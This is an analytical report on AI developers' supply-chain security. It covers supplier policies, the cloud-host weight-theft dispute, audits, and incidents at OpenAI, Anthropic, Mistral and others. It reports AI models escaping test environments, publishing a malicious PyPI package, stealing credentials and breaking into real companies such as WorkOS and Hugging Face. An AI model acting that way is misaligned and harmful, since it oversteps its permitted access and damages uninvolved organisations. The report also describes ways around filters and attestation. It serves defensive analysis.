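| Build records | Provenance metadata, with SLSA as an example | A build pipeline that checks signatures using SLSA, with no level given |
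| Programs on staff devices | Only approved software on every endpoint | Lists of approved programs in use, with no figure for how many devices they cover |
| Hardware | Staff devices bought directly from vetted manufacturers | Purchases from a restricted list of vetted vendors, and managed laptop configurations |
| Simulated attacks | Include a software supply-chain compromise | Simulated attacks carried out, with no scenarios given |

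Anthropic seems to have followed the plan fairly closely. The hardware entry is slightly broader than before, because "vetted vendors" could include companies that sell servers. But Anthropic mentions only laptops there, and a cloud provider would still choose the servers it rents out.

Anthropic says that its lists of approved programs, together with monitoring software, block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices. This modest claim is consistent with a security standard that does not cover attacks by intelligence services targeting the company.

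Anthropic now requires signed changes in repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure, with additional reviews for some changes and a designated team for the most important files. These rules would also help against a compromised supplier, because an attacker with a contractor's stolen login would find it harder to add code unnoticed. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

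Two other controls work regardless of which supplier an attacker came through. Anthropic has introduced the approval rule from its 2024 plan for access to the weights. Access also requires a physical security key and expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In May 2025 it called these limits "preliminary" and expected to need time to make them tight enough that undetected theft would be very difficult.

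Anthropic requires third-party partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, checks for tampering, protection against insiders and approval for access. This is stricter than a vendor questionnaire and close to what RAND recommends at SL3. Anthropic does not explain how it verifies that partners meet these requirements.

Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some staff or systems were outside some of the controls when the standard took effect. Exceptions are normal in a large company, but they matter a great deal if they include, for example, the researchers with the most access to the weights.

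### What the Risk Reports add

Anthropic now describes its security mainly in Risk Reports. The first one under its rewritten policy, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long and has an appendix of about two pages on model weight security. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 has a similarly short section. Both list "notable security controls".

Anthropic only has to disclose changes to safeguards that its reports describe. Two pages is too little space to describe more than 100 controls in any detail, so Anthropic could probably drop some supplier checks without having to tell anyone.

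The August 2026 report contains more direct evidence about suppliers because it discloses a failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

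Anthropic's quick response after a tip is reassuring about its incident team but less so about its monitoring, since the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors had legitimate accounts and stayed away from the weights, so the most prominent ASL-3 controls mostly did not apply to what they did.

### Restricted clusters and code written in-house

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation and describes what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* summarises the security measures. Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive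 models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also working to replace third-party software dependencies with its own code, which Claude helps to write.

The restricted clusters should limit the damage a compromised supplier can do. A malicious package inside one may still be able to read sensitive files, but it should have fewer ways to send them out. The clusters also still contain servers and network cards from outside suppliers. Anthropic plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

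The count of 18,000 repaired issues does not show how many were serious, how many were in outside code or how many flaws remain. In a passage quoted in the blog post *AI thinks different*, Amodei calls the number "representative" of what AI tools are finding across the industry. The blogger believes that other companies have found even more, but bases this only on a personal impression. In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, an article from the Anthropic team that runs simulated attacks, Chris Rohlf (2026) cautions that finding and fixing individual vulnerabilities "scales poorly". Even after repairing a critical flaw, a company knows nothing about the flaws it has yet to find. Rohlf recommends also removing or blocking code that a system does not need, so that attackers cannot reach the flaws in it.

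Replacing dependencies goes further. Suppose an engineer uses two functions from a large open-source library for reading files. Claude could write those functions in a few hundred lines, and Anthropic could delete the library and everything it depends on. An attacker who stole the library maintainer's password could then not get into Anthropic through that package, and Anthropic would no longer depend on a volunteer for repairs. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* says that most open-source projects make no commitment about service. RAND's SL5 advice on in-house software supports the same approach.

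But Anthropic would exchange a risk of sabotage for a risk of mistakes. Outside researchers cannot examine private code, and no other user will report a bug in it. Scanners that check packages against public lists of known vulnerabilities will not find its flaws either, since nobody publishes flaws in code that only one company has. And if Anthropic's engineers find a weakness in an open-source library and write a private replacement instead of repairing the library, the weakness may remain in everyone else's systems.

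The value of outside review is easy to exaggerate. The Bitcoin-stealing code of 2018 was in a popular package, yet users took weeks to notice it. For an obscure package with one tired maintainer, review inside Anthropic could well be better than what the package gets now. It would probably be worse than outside review for a major encryption library, which specialists have tried to break for years and where a subtle error can be disastrous.

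In an article on how it secures software development, Anthropic says that Claude assesses the security of new projects and that teams may approve their own if Claude rates the risk as low. If Claude also writes much of the code, the author and the reviewer may have the same blind spots. Worse, both could sabotage the project, a risk that Anthropic's own policy treats as serious. Review by a human or another company's model would reduce this danger but take somewhat longer.

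The policy makes most sense for small packages that run close to the weights. Anthropic would find it much harder to replace operating systems, compilers and the software that controls its accelerators, and these are also among the most valuable targets for a well-resourced attacker.

### The dispute over cloud hosts

Anthropic's models run in data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate. In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, an outside critic publicly argued that Anthropic was probably violating version 2.2 of its own policy.

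The argument has four steps:

1. The ASL-3 standard promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", and did not exempt those of Anthropic's hosts.
2. Claude was available in so many cloud regions that the weights had to be in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a host could give such a team physical access to the machines, and the team could alter the access logs or redirect a new installation of the model to a machine it controlled.
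4. With that much access, a competent team could copy the weights from memory while the model was running.

The critic cited a paper on confidential computing in which Anthropic describes what protection against physical attack would require. Most of those measures were not standard in data centres. The critic did not think such a theft was likely. They guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three hosts had a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic was more concerned about whether Anthropic's written commitments meant anything.

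Anthropic's deputy chief of information security replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, including on cloud hosts, and that he could not discuss particular partners. Another employee replied that the scenario was out of scope because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. On this reading, people at a partner company can be insiders if they have authorised access to the weights.

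The policy's text mostly supports the critic. The standard's list of attackers mentions "internal employees", and a footnote to those words excludes sophisticated insiders. Amazon's data-centre managers are not internal employees of Anthropic in any ordinary sense. The policy's separate criterion for third-party environments would also lose much of its purpose if the exclusion covered everyone at a partner who could reach the machines. The supply-chain attacks Anthropic considered in its activation report also included attacks on cloud providers.

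Anthropic's reading has some support. Security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, including contractors and partners, and the footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". But that wording is broader than Anthropic's reading. It could also cover technicians who can reach a server but have no permission to see the weights, and the same Anthropic employee later said he regarded those people as in scope. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them but acknowledged that he did not know all the details.

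This narrowed the dispute to the factual question of whether someone at a host with physical access, but no permission to use the weights, could steal them. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to a customer's machine. That is good protection against a dishonest administrator but weaker protection against a team with tools and unlimited time at the server, and it is not evidence about Google or Microsoft. Nobody has published evidence that would settle the question, such as the results of a test in which outside experts with a technician's access try to extract a model.

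The published evidence gives the critic a good case that the attackers were in scope, but a weaker case that Anthropic was failing to stop them. The standard required a high level of protection against most theft attempts, not complete protection, and three large companies have strong commercial and legal reasons not to steal from a customer.

The Anthropic employee took the dispute as a sign that such detailed policies were probably unwise. A rewrite of the policy a few months later removed the disputed wording, but the model weights still have to run on hardware that someone controls.

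### What certificates prove about suppliers

By May 2025 Anthropic had four forms of assurance from independent assessors: a SOC 2 Type 2 report, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (for managing AI systems) and CSA STAR Level 2 (for cloud services). All four cover suppliers to some extent.

In a SOC 2 audit, the auditor tests the controls the company has described. A typical control might be an annual security review of every important vendor. The auditor selects some vendors, asks for their files and checks that the reviews took place during the period. This is evidence that the company follows a procedure, but not that the vendors are secure, because the auditor doesn't usually visit them and a file may contain little more than a questionnaire the vendor filled in.

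If a developer's SOC 2 audit leaves out its cloud host, a customer needs the host's own SOC 2 report to learn whether an auditor has tested the host's controls. For example, an excellent SOC 2 report on Anthropic might not show whether a technician at Amazon can reach the weights. The developer's and host's reports are usually confidential, so the public knows only that they exist.

If a company has included the supplier controls in its ISO 27001 system, the auditor will look at how it chooses suppliers, what it puts in their contracts and how it handles the risks of technology it buys. The auditor returns for shorter checks, usually every year, and the certificate has to be renewed after three years. The company still decides how much risk to accept, so it could, for example, leave server firmware unexamined and remain certified.

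Either kind of auditor might notice that the purchase of the network cards from an unknown reseller had bypassed the approved process, if it was in the sample. Neither would normally examine the cards. If the company's process allowed such purchases, the auditor might have nothing to report.

The many flaws that AI tools have found are a further reason for caution. *AI thinks different* claims that companies with formal audits, bug bounties and their own red teams are still finding thousands of vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos. The claim is anecdotal but plausible, because an audit of procedures doesn't look for every flaw in the code.

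### Auditing the developers' claims

A 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and co-authors would go further than these certificates. It defines frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously verifying developers' safety and security claims and assessing their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would get deep access to non-public information. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

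For supply chains, the main advantage is that the auditor could check whether a company's public claims are true. To check Anthropic's claim that it buys hardware from vetted vendors, an auditor could compare the vendor list with a year of invoices, ask whether the list covers servers as well as laptops, and find out what the vetting involved. For the cloud-host dispute, the auditor could read the partner contracts and interview the people who approved them. The company could keep the details secret and publish only the conclusion.

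However, the proposal does not by itself set a standard for suppliers. If a developer claims little about its hardware, an auditor has little to verify and would need an outside benchmark such as RAND's levels or NIST SP 800-161. The auditor would also need help from cloud providers and chip makers, which have their own secrets to protect and no obligation to cooperate unless a contract requires it. Few auditing firms are likely to have experts in both AI and server firmware.

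The outside reviews known so far are much narrower. Third parties audited the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested what the company calls important improvements. Anthropic has not named the auditors in its report or published their findings, so it is unclear how closely they looked at suppliers. Anthropic also hires outside specialists to simulate attacks. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design of Amazon's Nitro system and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims about staff access. This is the most relevant published review of a supplier, but it assessed one company's design and did not trace the parts in the finished servers.

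Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of the company's investors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Amodei writes that the company has also started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says that AI companies are not granting the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also supports independent audits of risk reports, but asks who would choose the auditors and decide what the reports must contain.

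Both of his concerns apply to suppliers. Details of server purchases and cloud contracts are commercially sensitive, so a company may well withhold them from an evaluator who is there mainly to study its models. No developer seems to have published an outside review of its hardware and software supply chain, from the supplier to the machines that hold the weights.

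## Supply-chain incidents at AI developers

After a successful attack, a company often has to tell its customers which supplier the attacker came through, what the attacker could reach and which safeguard was missing. Incident notices can therefore contain details that policies and certificates leave out. OpenAI's notices are the most useful, because the company suffered two similar attacks about six weeks apart and began introducing new controls between them.

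### OpenAI and the malicious Axios release

Axios is a widely used JavaScript library for sending requests over the internet. On 31 March 2026, attackers who had hijacked a developer's account published two infected versions of it, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), an article from the unrelated news outlet Axios. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

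The malicious code reached OpenAI through an automated workflow on GitHub that signs the company's Mac applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the workflow downloaded and ran one of the infected versions and had access to a signing certificate. Macs use the certificate to confirm that an app such as ChatGPT Desktop comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole it could pass off malware as an OpenAI product.

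OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of the workflow's steps that the attackers probably did not get the certificate. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

Axios would easily have passed the reputation test in OpenAI's supplier clause. But the misconfigured workflow that OpenAI calls the root cause is harder to reconcile with the clause's promise of continuous vetting. The workflow identified an outside component by a floating tag, which can later point to different code, rather than by an exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager reject versions published too recently. Whether this breached the clause is debatable, since the clause protects models above a capability threshold and the workflow signs desktop apps. OpenAI does not mention its Preparedness Framework in the notice.

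OpenAI corrected the workflow, replaced the certificate and hired an outside forensics firm. It also sped up the company-wide rollout of stronger protection for the credentials in its build systems, package-manager settings that include a minimum release age, and software that checks the provenance of new packages.

### OpenAI and the TanStack compromise

In May 2026, attackers got into the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that they manipulated TanStack's automated build to obtain the build's own publishing credential. TanStack said that nobody had stolen a maintainer's password or token. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* counts 84 malicious packages and links the attack to a criminal group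 called TeamPCP.

The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and, through them, some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories, but says they took no other code or information. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company replaced its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. It had recently replaced the macOS certificate because of the Axios incident. The old certificate was due to go out of use on 8 May, and on 13 May OpenAI announced that it was replacing the new one too.

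NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites people familiar with the company who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. If they are right, the attackers could have taken much more, since an infected laptop could expose algorithmic secrets without any access to model weights. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

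The same supplier clause applied, with the same uncertainty about its scope. This time OpenAI was more specific about why its controls had failed. It was still phasing in the post-Axios measures, and the two devices "did not have the updated configurations that would have prevented the download". OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced credentials, temporarily restricted code deployment and again hired outside investigators. It said it would keep investing in checks on third-party components, but gave no date for finishing the rollout.

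### What the two OpenAI cases show about controls

These two cases are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in the published record, since they involve the same company, a similar kind of attack and a known change in controls between them. OpenAI thinks it probably lost nothing in March, but it certainly lost some credentials in May, so a simple comparison of outcomes would make it look as if the new controls had made things worse.

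It is more useful to compare devices that had the new settings in May with devices that did not. Both infected devices lacked the new settings, but OpenAI has not published how many devices it had already updated, so this could easily be a coincidence. If the settings had no effect and the malware was equally likely to reach any device, the chance that both infected devices would lack the settings is 81 percent if OpenAI had updated 10 percent of its devices, 25 percent if it had updated half, and 1 percent if it had updated 90 percent.

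OpenAI's claim that the updated settings would have prevented the download is credible because the malicious package was new, and a minimum release age blocks new packages whether or not anyone has recognised them as malicious. This assumes that the waiting period was long enough and that the employees could not bypass it. OpenAI has an interest in saying that its solution was sound but late, although it also had to admit that it had left employees exposed to a type of attack it already knew about.

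A waiting period only helps if someone else discovers the malicious code before the period ends. It would have done little against the Bitcoin-stealing code of 2018, which stayed hidden for weeks. It also delays legitimate security fixes unless staff can make exceptions, and an attacker might get an exception by disguising a malicious release as an urgent fix.

The case is less encouraging for provenance checks. According to ThaiCERT, the malware could reportedly create valid provenance records at SLSA Level 3, which RAND recommends at SL4. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the packages came from TanStack's legitimate release process, which the attackers had taken over during a build. A record could therefore correctly identify where a package was built even if the package contained malware. TanStack's process arguably did not meet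 Level 3, because the attack exploited a shared cache that the level's isolation rule should exclude, but a buyer who checks only the signature would not discover this.

OpenAI's experience therefore supports using a waiting period, or minimum release age, against malicious packages that others detect quickly. It also shows that the protection depends on which devices have the control. In early May, OpenAI could have truthfully told an auditor that it used a minimum release age while some employees' laptops remained unprotected.

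### Malware in developers' own packages

The TanStack attack also caused an AI developer to distribute malware. Mistral publishes software kits that customers use to connect their programs to its models. In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) says that an automated worm from the attack led to the publication of infected versions of these kits, and that the investigation found one affected developer device. The infected versions were available on two public package indexes for roughly three hours each. The JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version collected credentials from customers' Linux machines.

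Mistral reports no effect on its wider infrastructure. The Hacker News reports that TeamPCP threatened to leak about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's internal source code and asked $25,000 for it. TeamPCP's claim to have the code is unverified, and criminals selling data have an incentive to exaggerate. The two accounts could both be true, because someone can copy source code from a laptop without entering a data centre.

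Mistral is not on METR's list of companies with safety frameworks, so there is no supplier clause to compare with its conduct. In its advisory, Mistral tells customers how to find the infected versions and replace exposed credentials, but does not announce any change in how it releases its own packages.

Microsoft had a similar incident in November 2026. Two releases of its Agent Framework, a Python package for building AI agents, contained code that stole credentials. The package had about 41,000 downloads a week. Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026) reports that Microsoft called the uploads unauthorised but did not explain how they happened. The security firm Wiz believes the attacker had a certificate and private key for Microsoft's internal signing service. If so, this is the kind of abuse OpenAI feared when it replaced its certificates.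 Microsoft's safety framework refers loosely to NIST's secure development practices, but that reference probably does not cover a separate developer tool.

Attackers can alter a developer's product before it reaches customers, even if the developer's own release process is secure. In October 2026, an attacker put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on a marketplace run by Cursor, a code editor company. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to reach stored records containing more credentials. The tampered extension stayed on the marketplace for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

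Cursor removed the extension, replaced credentials and stopped sending traffic to Fireworks. The article reports no breach of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had no direct control over the exposed key, but users who installed the extension had reason to think it was Anthropic's software. None of Anthropic's supplier commitments, past or present, covers another company's marketplace.

### Suppliers that hold data or logins

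Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. In November 2025, an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported customer data. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the attack began with a fraudulent text message. The attack did not involve OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers among the exposed data. The attacker did not get chats, passwords, payment details or API keys. The exposed data could help someone write convincing phishing messages, but it did not give direct access to model weights.

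OpenAI's supplier clause is meant to protect its most capable models, so it applies poorly to an analytics firm like Mixpanel. OpenAI nonetheless dropped Mixpanel, expanded its security reviews of other vendors and raised its requirements for all of them. These reviews may improve security at companies that want OpenAI's business. They would not have prevented the Axios incident a few months later, because the maintainers of a free library have no contract with OpenAI and don't have to answer its questionnaires.

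The breach of Mercor could have affected AI developers more seriously. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting programs to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). TeamPCP had planted malicious code in the library. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

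Lapsus$, the group behind the Okta breach described earlier, later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Samples appeared to contain internal messages and recordings of contractors at work. Nolan also mentions reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects, but calls them unconfirmed. If the reports are accurate, competitors could learn how a developer trains its models. The developer's own limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, because Mercor already had the information.

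OpenAI's supplier clause would fit Mercor better than Mixpanel, since Mercor's work helps shape the models. It is unknown whether Mercor met OpenAI's standard or Anthropic's requirement that partners match its controls. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a WIRED report that Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

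In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly by using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) described the group as a handful of users in a Discord chat. Bloomberg's source said they had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

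Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment and had no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems. This may be the same incident as the contractor access disclosed in its August Risk Report. The timing fits, but the Risk Report refers to data-labelling firms and the press reports refer to an evaluator. By then, Anthropic's policy no longer had a supplier criterion, and its old ASL-3 standard had focused on theft of the weights, which these users did not need.

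WorkOS is potentially a more dangerous supplier because it provides login systems. *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (Antipov, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. In October 2026, an AI agent broke into an internal WorkOS sales tool and copied records in bulk. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, a security researcher had been testing the agent, which escaped from its test environment.

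The agent took contact details, account histories and excerpts from customer conversations. WorkOS says the incident affected only its sales and support data, and an outside forensics firm agreed. There is no public evidence that the records included OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Even if they did, the data would help someone impersonate WorkOS but not log in as a developer's employee. The researcher says they deleted the data, which is difficult for others to verify.

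OpenAI's clause on continuous vetting would plausibly apply to a login provider, but the cause of this breach would have been difficult to find from outside. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a better-protected platform, but the tool the agent entered was still on the old one. A vendor review that covered only the new platform would probably have missed the problem. Like OpenAI in May, WorkOS had chosen a sensible control but had not finished applying it. It has since secured the tool's login and restricted access to its other internal tools.

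### A testing firm shared by several developers

Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, runs simulated computer networks in which developers test their models' hacking skills. Some of its test environments had internet access that the developers did not expect, and models from several companies used it to enter real organisations' systems. Nobody is known to have broken into Irregular itself.

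Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI disclosed an incident on 4 August, according to EDRM (2026), and Meta confirmed another the same week. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying its model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Irregular described these as the same problem with the test environment.

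The developers' weights and internal systems do not seem to have been at risk. Anthropic, for example, ran the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems. The tests instead harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part in them. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data.

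OpenAI's promise to vet and monitor suppliers and Anthropic's promise that partners have equivalent controls could both cover Irregular, but the companies wrote those promises mainly to prevent theft. Of the developers compared earlier, only Microsoft sets a security condition specifically for outside evaluators, and that condition is vague. Trying to open a website from inside the test environment would have revealed the problem within minutes, whereas a review of Irregular's policies, or a certificate covering them, might have missed it.

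Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, with better checks of internet access and live monitoring. It paused its cybersecurity tests the day it found suspicious activity and promised to check its vendors more rigorously. Irregular said it was preparing guidance on running such tests safely. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a firm that leading AI companies had trusted to test their models. Because those companies relied on the same firm, its mistake affected them too.

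This complicates proposals for more outside testing, because each additional evaluator is another supplier to secure. That risk calls for careful vetting of evaluators, but it hardly justifies letting developers test only themselves. Anthropic found these incidents only by searching its own records after an attack by another company's models.

### Developers as a source of harm to others

One of the incidents at Irregular was a supply-chain attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI as part of what it took to be a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to reach more of its systems.

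PyPI's own security systems removed the package. The quick removal supports the case for a waiting period, since a user who waited a day would have avoided the package. But companies that delay new packages depend on others to take the risk of examining them first. In this case, the malicious package ran on the security company's scanner while the scanner was examining it.

Supplier clauses are meant to keep compromised components out of a developer's systems, so they do not address this kind of harm, in which the developer's model put a compromised component into other people's systems. After the incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring of test runs. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the company also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. That access covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, so METR could find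 cases that Anthropic missed.

In a separate evaluation, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had planted malicious code in a real software project. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* notes that this test allowed internet access, so the incident had a different cause from those at Irregular.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models and datasets. Many organisations get models and data from Hugging Face, so a breach there can put far more people at risk than a breach of an ordinary company. Anthropic distinguishes this case from its own because the Claude models had an open path to the internet and did not have to break out.

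The danger came from OpenAI's own test, so even following its supplier clause perfectly would not have prevented the attack. The relevant safeguards are isolating and monitoring the model. OpenAI's decision in August to rewrite its Preparedness Framework is the clearest example so far of an incident leading a developer to announce a policy change.

### Hardware

None of these incidents began with a tampered server, accelerator or network card. In the closest case, the US Justice Department announced on 13 October 2026 that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The engineer allegedly brought in his own device, so the case is evidence about insider risk and physical security, and a rule on buying equipment from vetted manufacturers would not have helped.

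None of these cases involves tampered hardware, but that is weak evidence about how common such tampering is. A malicious package leaves copies in public indexes, where thousands of people can examine it, while altered firmware may exist only on the victim's machines. A company that finds altered firmware may also have strong reasons to tell only the government. Finally, criminals and misdirected models caused most of these cases, whereas the most likely hardware attackers are intelligence services.

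### Why case reports are a poor guide to frequency

Most attacks that fail never become public. If OpenAI's new package settings had blocked malicious TanStack code on a hundred laptops, nobody would have needed new certificates, and OpenAI would have had little reason to disclose it. Collections of public incidents therefore include many examples of missing controls and very few of controls that worked. This can make a good control look useless, especially when the companies that use it also monitor their systems more closely and detect more intrusions.

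Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. Anthropic had managed to contact two organisations about its models' intrusions, and neither had detected them. WorkOS discovered its breach five days after the first confirmed access, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. An attacker who avoided copying records in bulk might have gone undetected for longer.

The incidents that companies disclose tend to be ones that require customers to act. OpenAI needed Mac users to update their apps after both package attacks, and Mistral's customers had to check whether they had installed an infected version. If someone stole a description of a new training method, customers would have nothing to update, and the company would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Public notices may therefore overrepresent stolen credentials and customer data compared with the theft of models and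 research, which is the main concern in safety frameworks.

Suppliers also disclose incidents selectively. In August, The Record asked Irregular whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the same problem, and Irregular declined to give details. Google has since emerged as another affected client. According to the AI Incident Database, a Gemini model reportedly entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May 2026. Google said that the model had stopped each time it recognised a real target and that no harm had resulted.

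Companies' own accounts can also be incomplete, even when honest. OpenAI amended its Mixpanel notice three weeks later to say that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users. It said it had notified those users from the start. After the attack on Optimizely, a website-testing company hit in the same month as Microsoft, outside researchers found malicious code that had been active three and a half hours before the company's timeline began. Customers who relied on that timeline could have searched the wrong logs.

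The notices also do not provide a reliable count of incidents. TeamPCP's campaign led to separate reports from Mercor, OpenAI and Mistral, while a single problem at Irregular caused several incidents at several developers. The two accounts of contractors using Mythos Preview may describe one event. Different counting rules could double the total for the same year.

Developers could make such reports much more informative without revealing anything useful to an attacker. After the TanStack incident, OpenAI could have published how many devices had the new settings, how many devices with and without them tried to install a malicious package, and how many of those attempts succeeded in each group.

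## Laboratory tests of hardware attacks and hardware checks

No publicly known incident at an AI developer has begun with a tampered server, so most evidence about hardware attacks comes from laboratories. Researchers buy the processors that cloud providers use and try to defeat their security protections. Since 2025, many have focused on attestation, the check a developer can use to decide which servers may receive its model weights.

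### How a server proves what it is running

Suppose a developer keeps its weights encrypted and wants to load them onto a rented server. A typical check has five steps:

1. When the server starts, a security processor runs code that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the chip. Everything later depends on this code, so engineers call it the root of trust.
2. This code measures the firmware it loads next. A measurement is usually a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes.
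3. The security processor puts the measurements in a report and signs it with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret in the chip.
4. The developer's own machine checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, the developer's machine sends the key that decrypts the weights.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the chip maker issues the certificate for the attestation key, so the developer ultimately has to trust the chip maker.

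GPUs need their own check. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the developer verifies one report from the main processor and another from the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed, and the links between the chips are also encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the older H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs.

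Attestation should catch altered firmware, but only firmware that the report covers. AMD's system for servers, SEV-SNP, reports on the customer's virtual machine and the security processor's firmware version, but not on the server board's firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the design assumes the board firmware is hostile and keeps it out of the virtual machine's memory. If an intelligence service used a board maker's stolen key to install malicious firmware, the server could therefore pass the check, but the firmware should be unable to read the weights.

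Attestation would not reveal a backdoor designed into the chip, because the chip would correctly report approved firmware and sign the report with a genuine key. A stolen attestation key is just as serious, because the thief can sign a false report on any computer. A valid report also does not establish where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. The server could be in a guarded data centre or on the attacker's premises.

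### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on attestation and on encrypting a server's memory while it runs. In September 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, an attack on that encryption. They placed a small circuit board (an interposer) between the processor and a memory module and used it to access protected memory. KU Leuven says the board cost less than 50 euros and that the attack worked on both Intel and AMD servers. It also says the attack leaves no trace, and suggests that an attacker could get the necessary access through data-centre maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme.

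A month later, another group published *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), an attack that works on DDR5, the newer generation of server memory. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Their interposer only reads traffic between the processor and the memory, so the attacker must also control the server's operating system to make the right data pass through it.

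Listening is enough because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. The researchers could match encrypted values to known ones and work out a secret key piece by piece. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that still counted as trusted.

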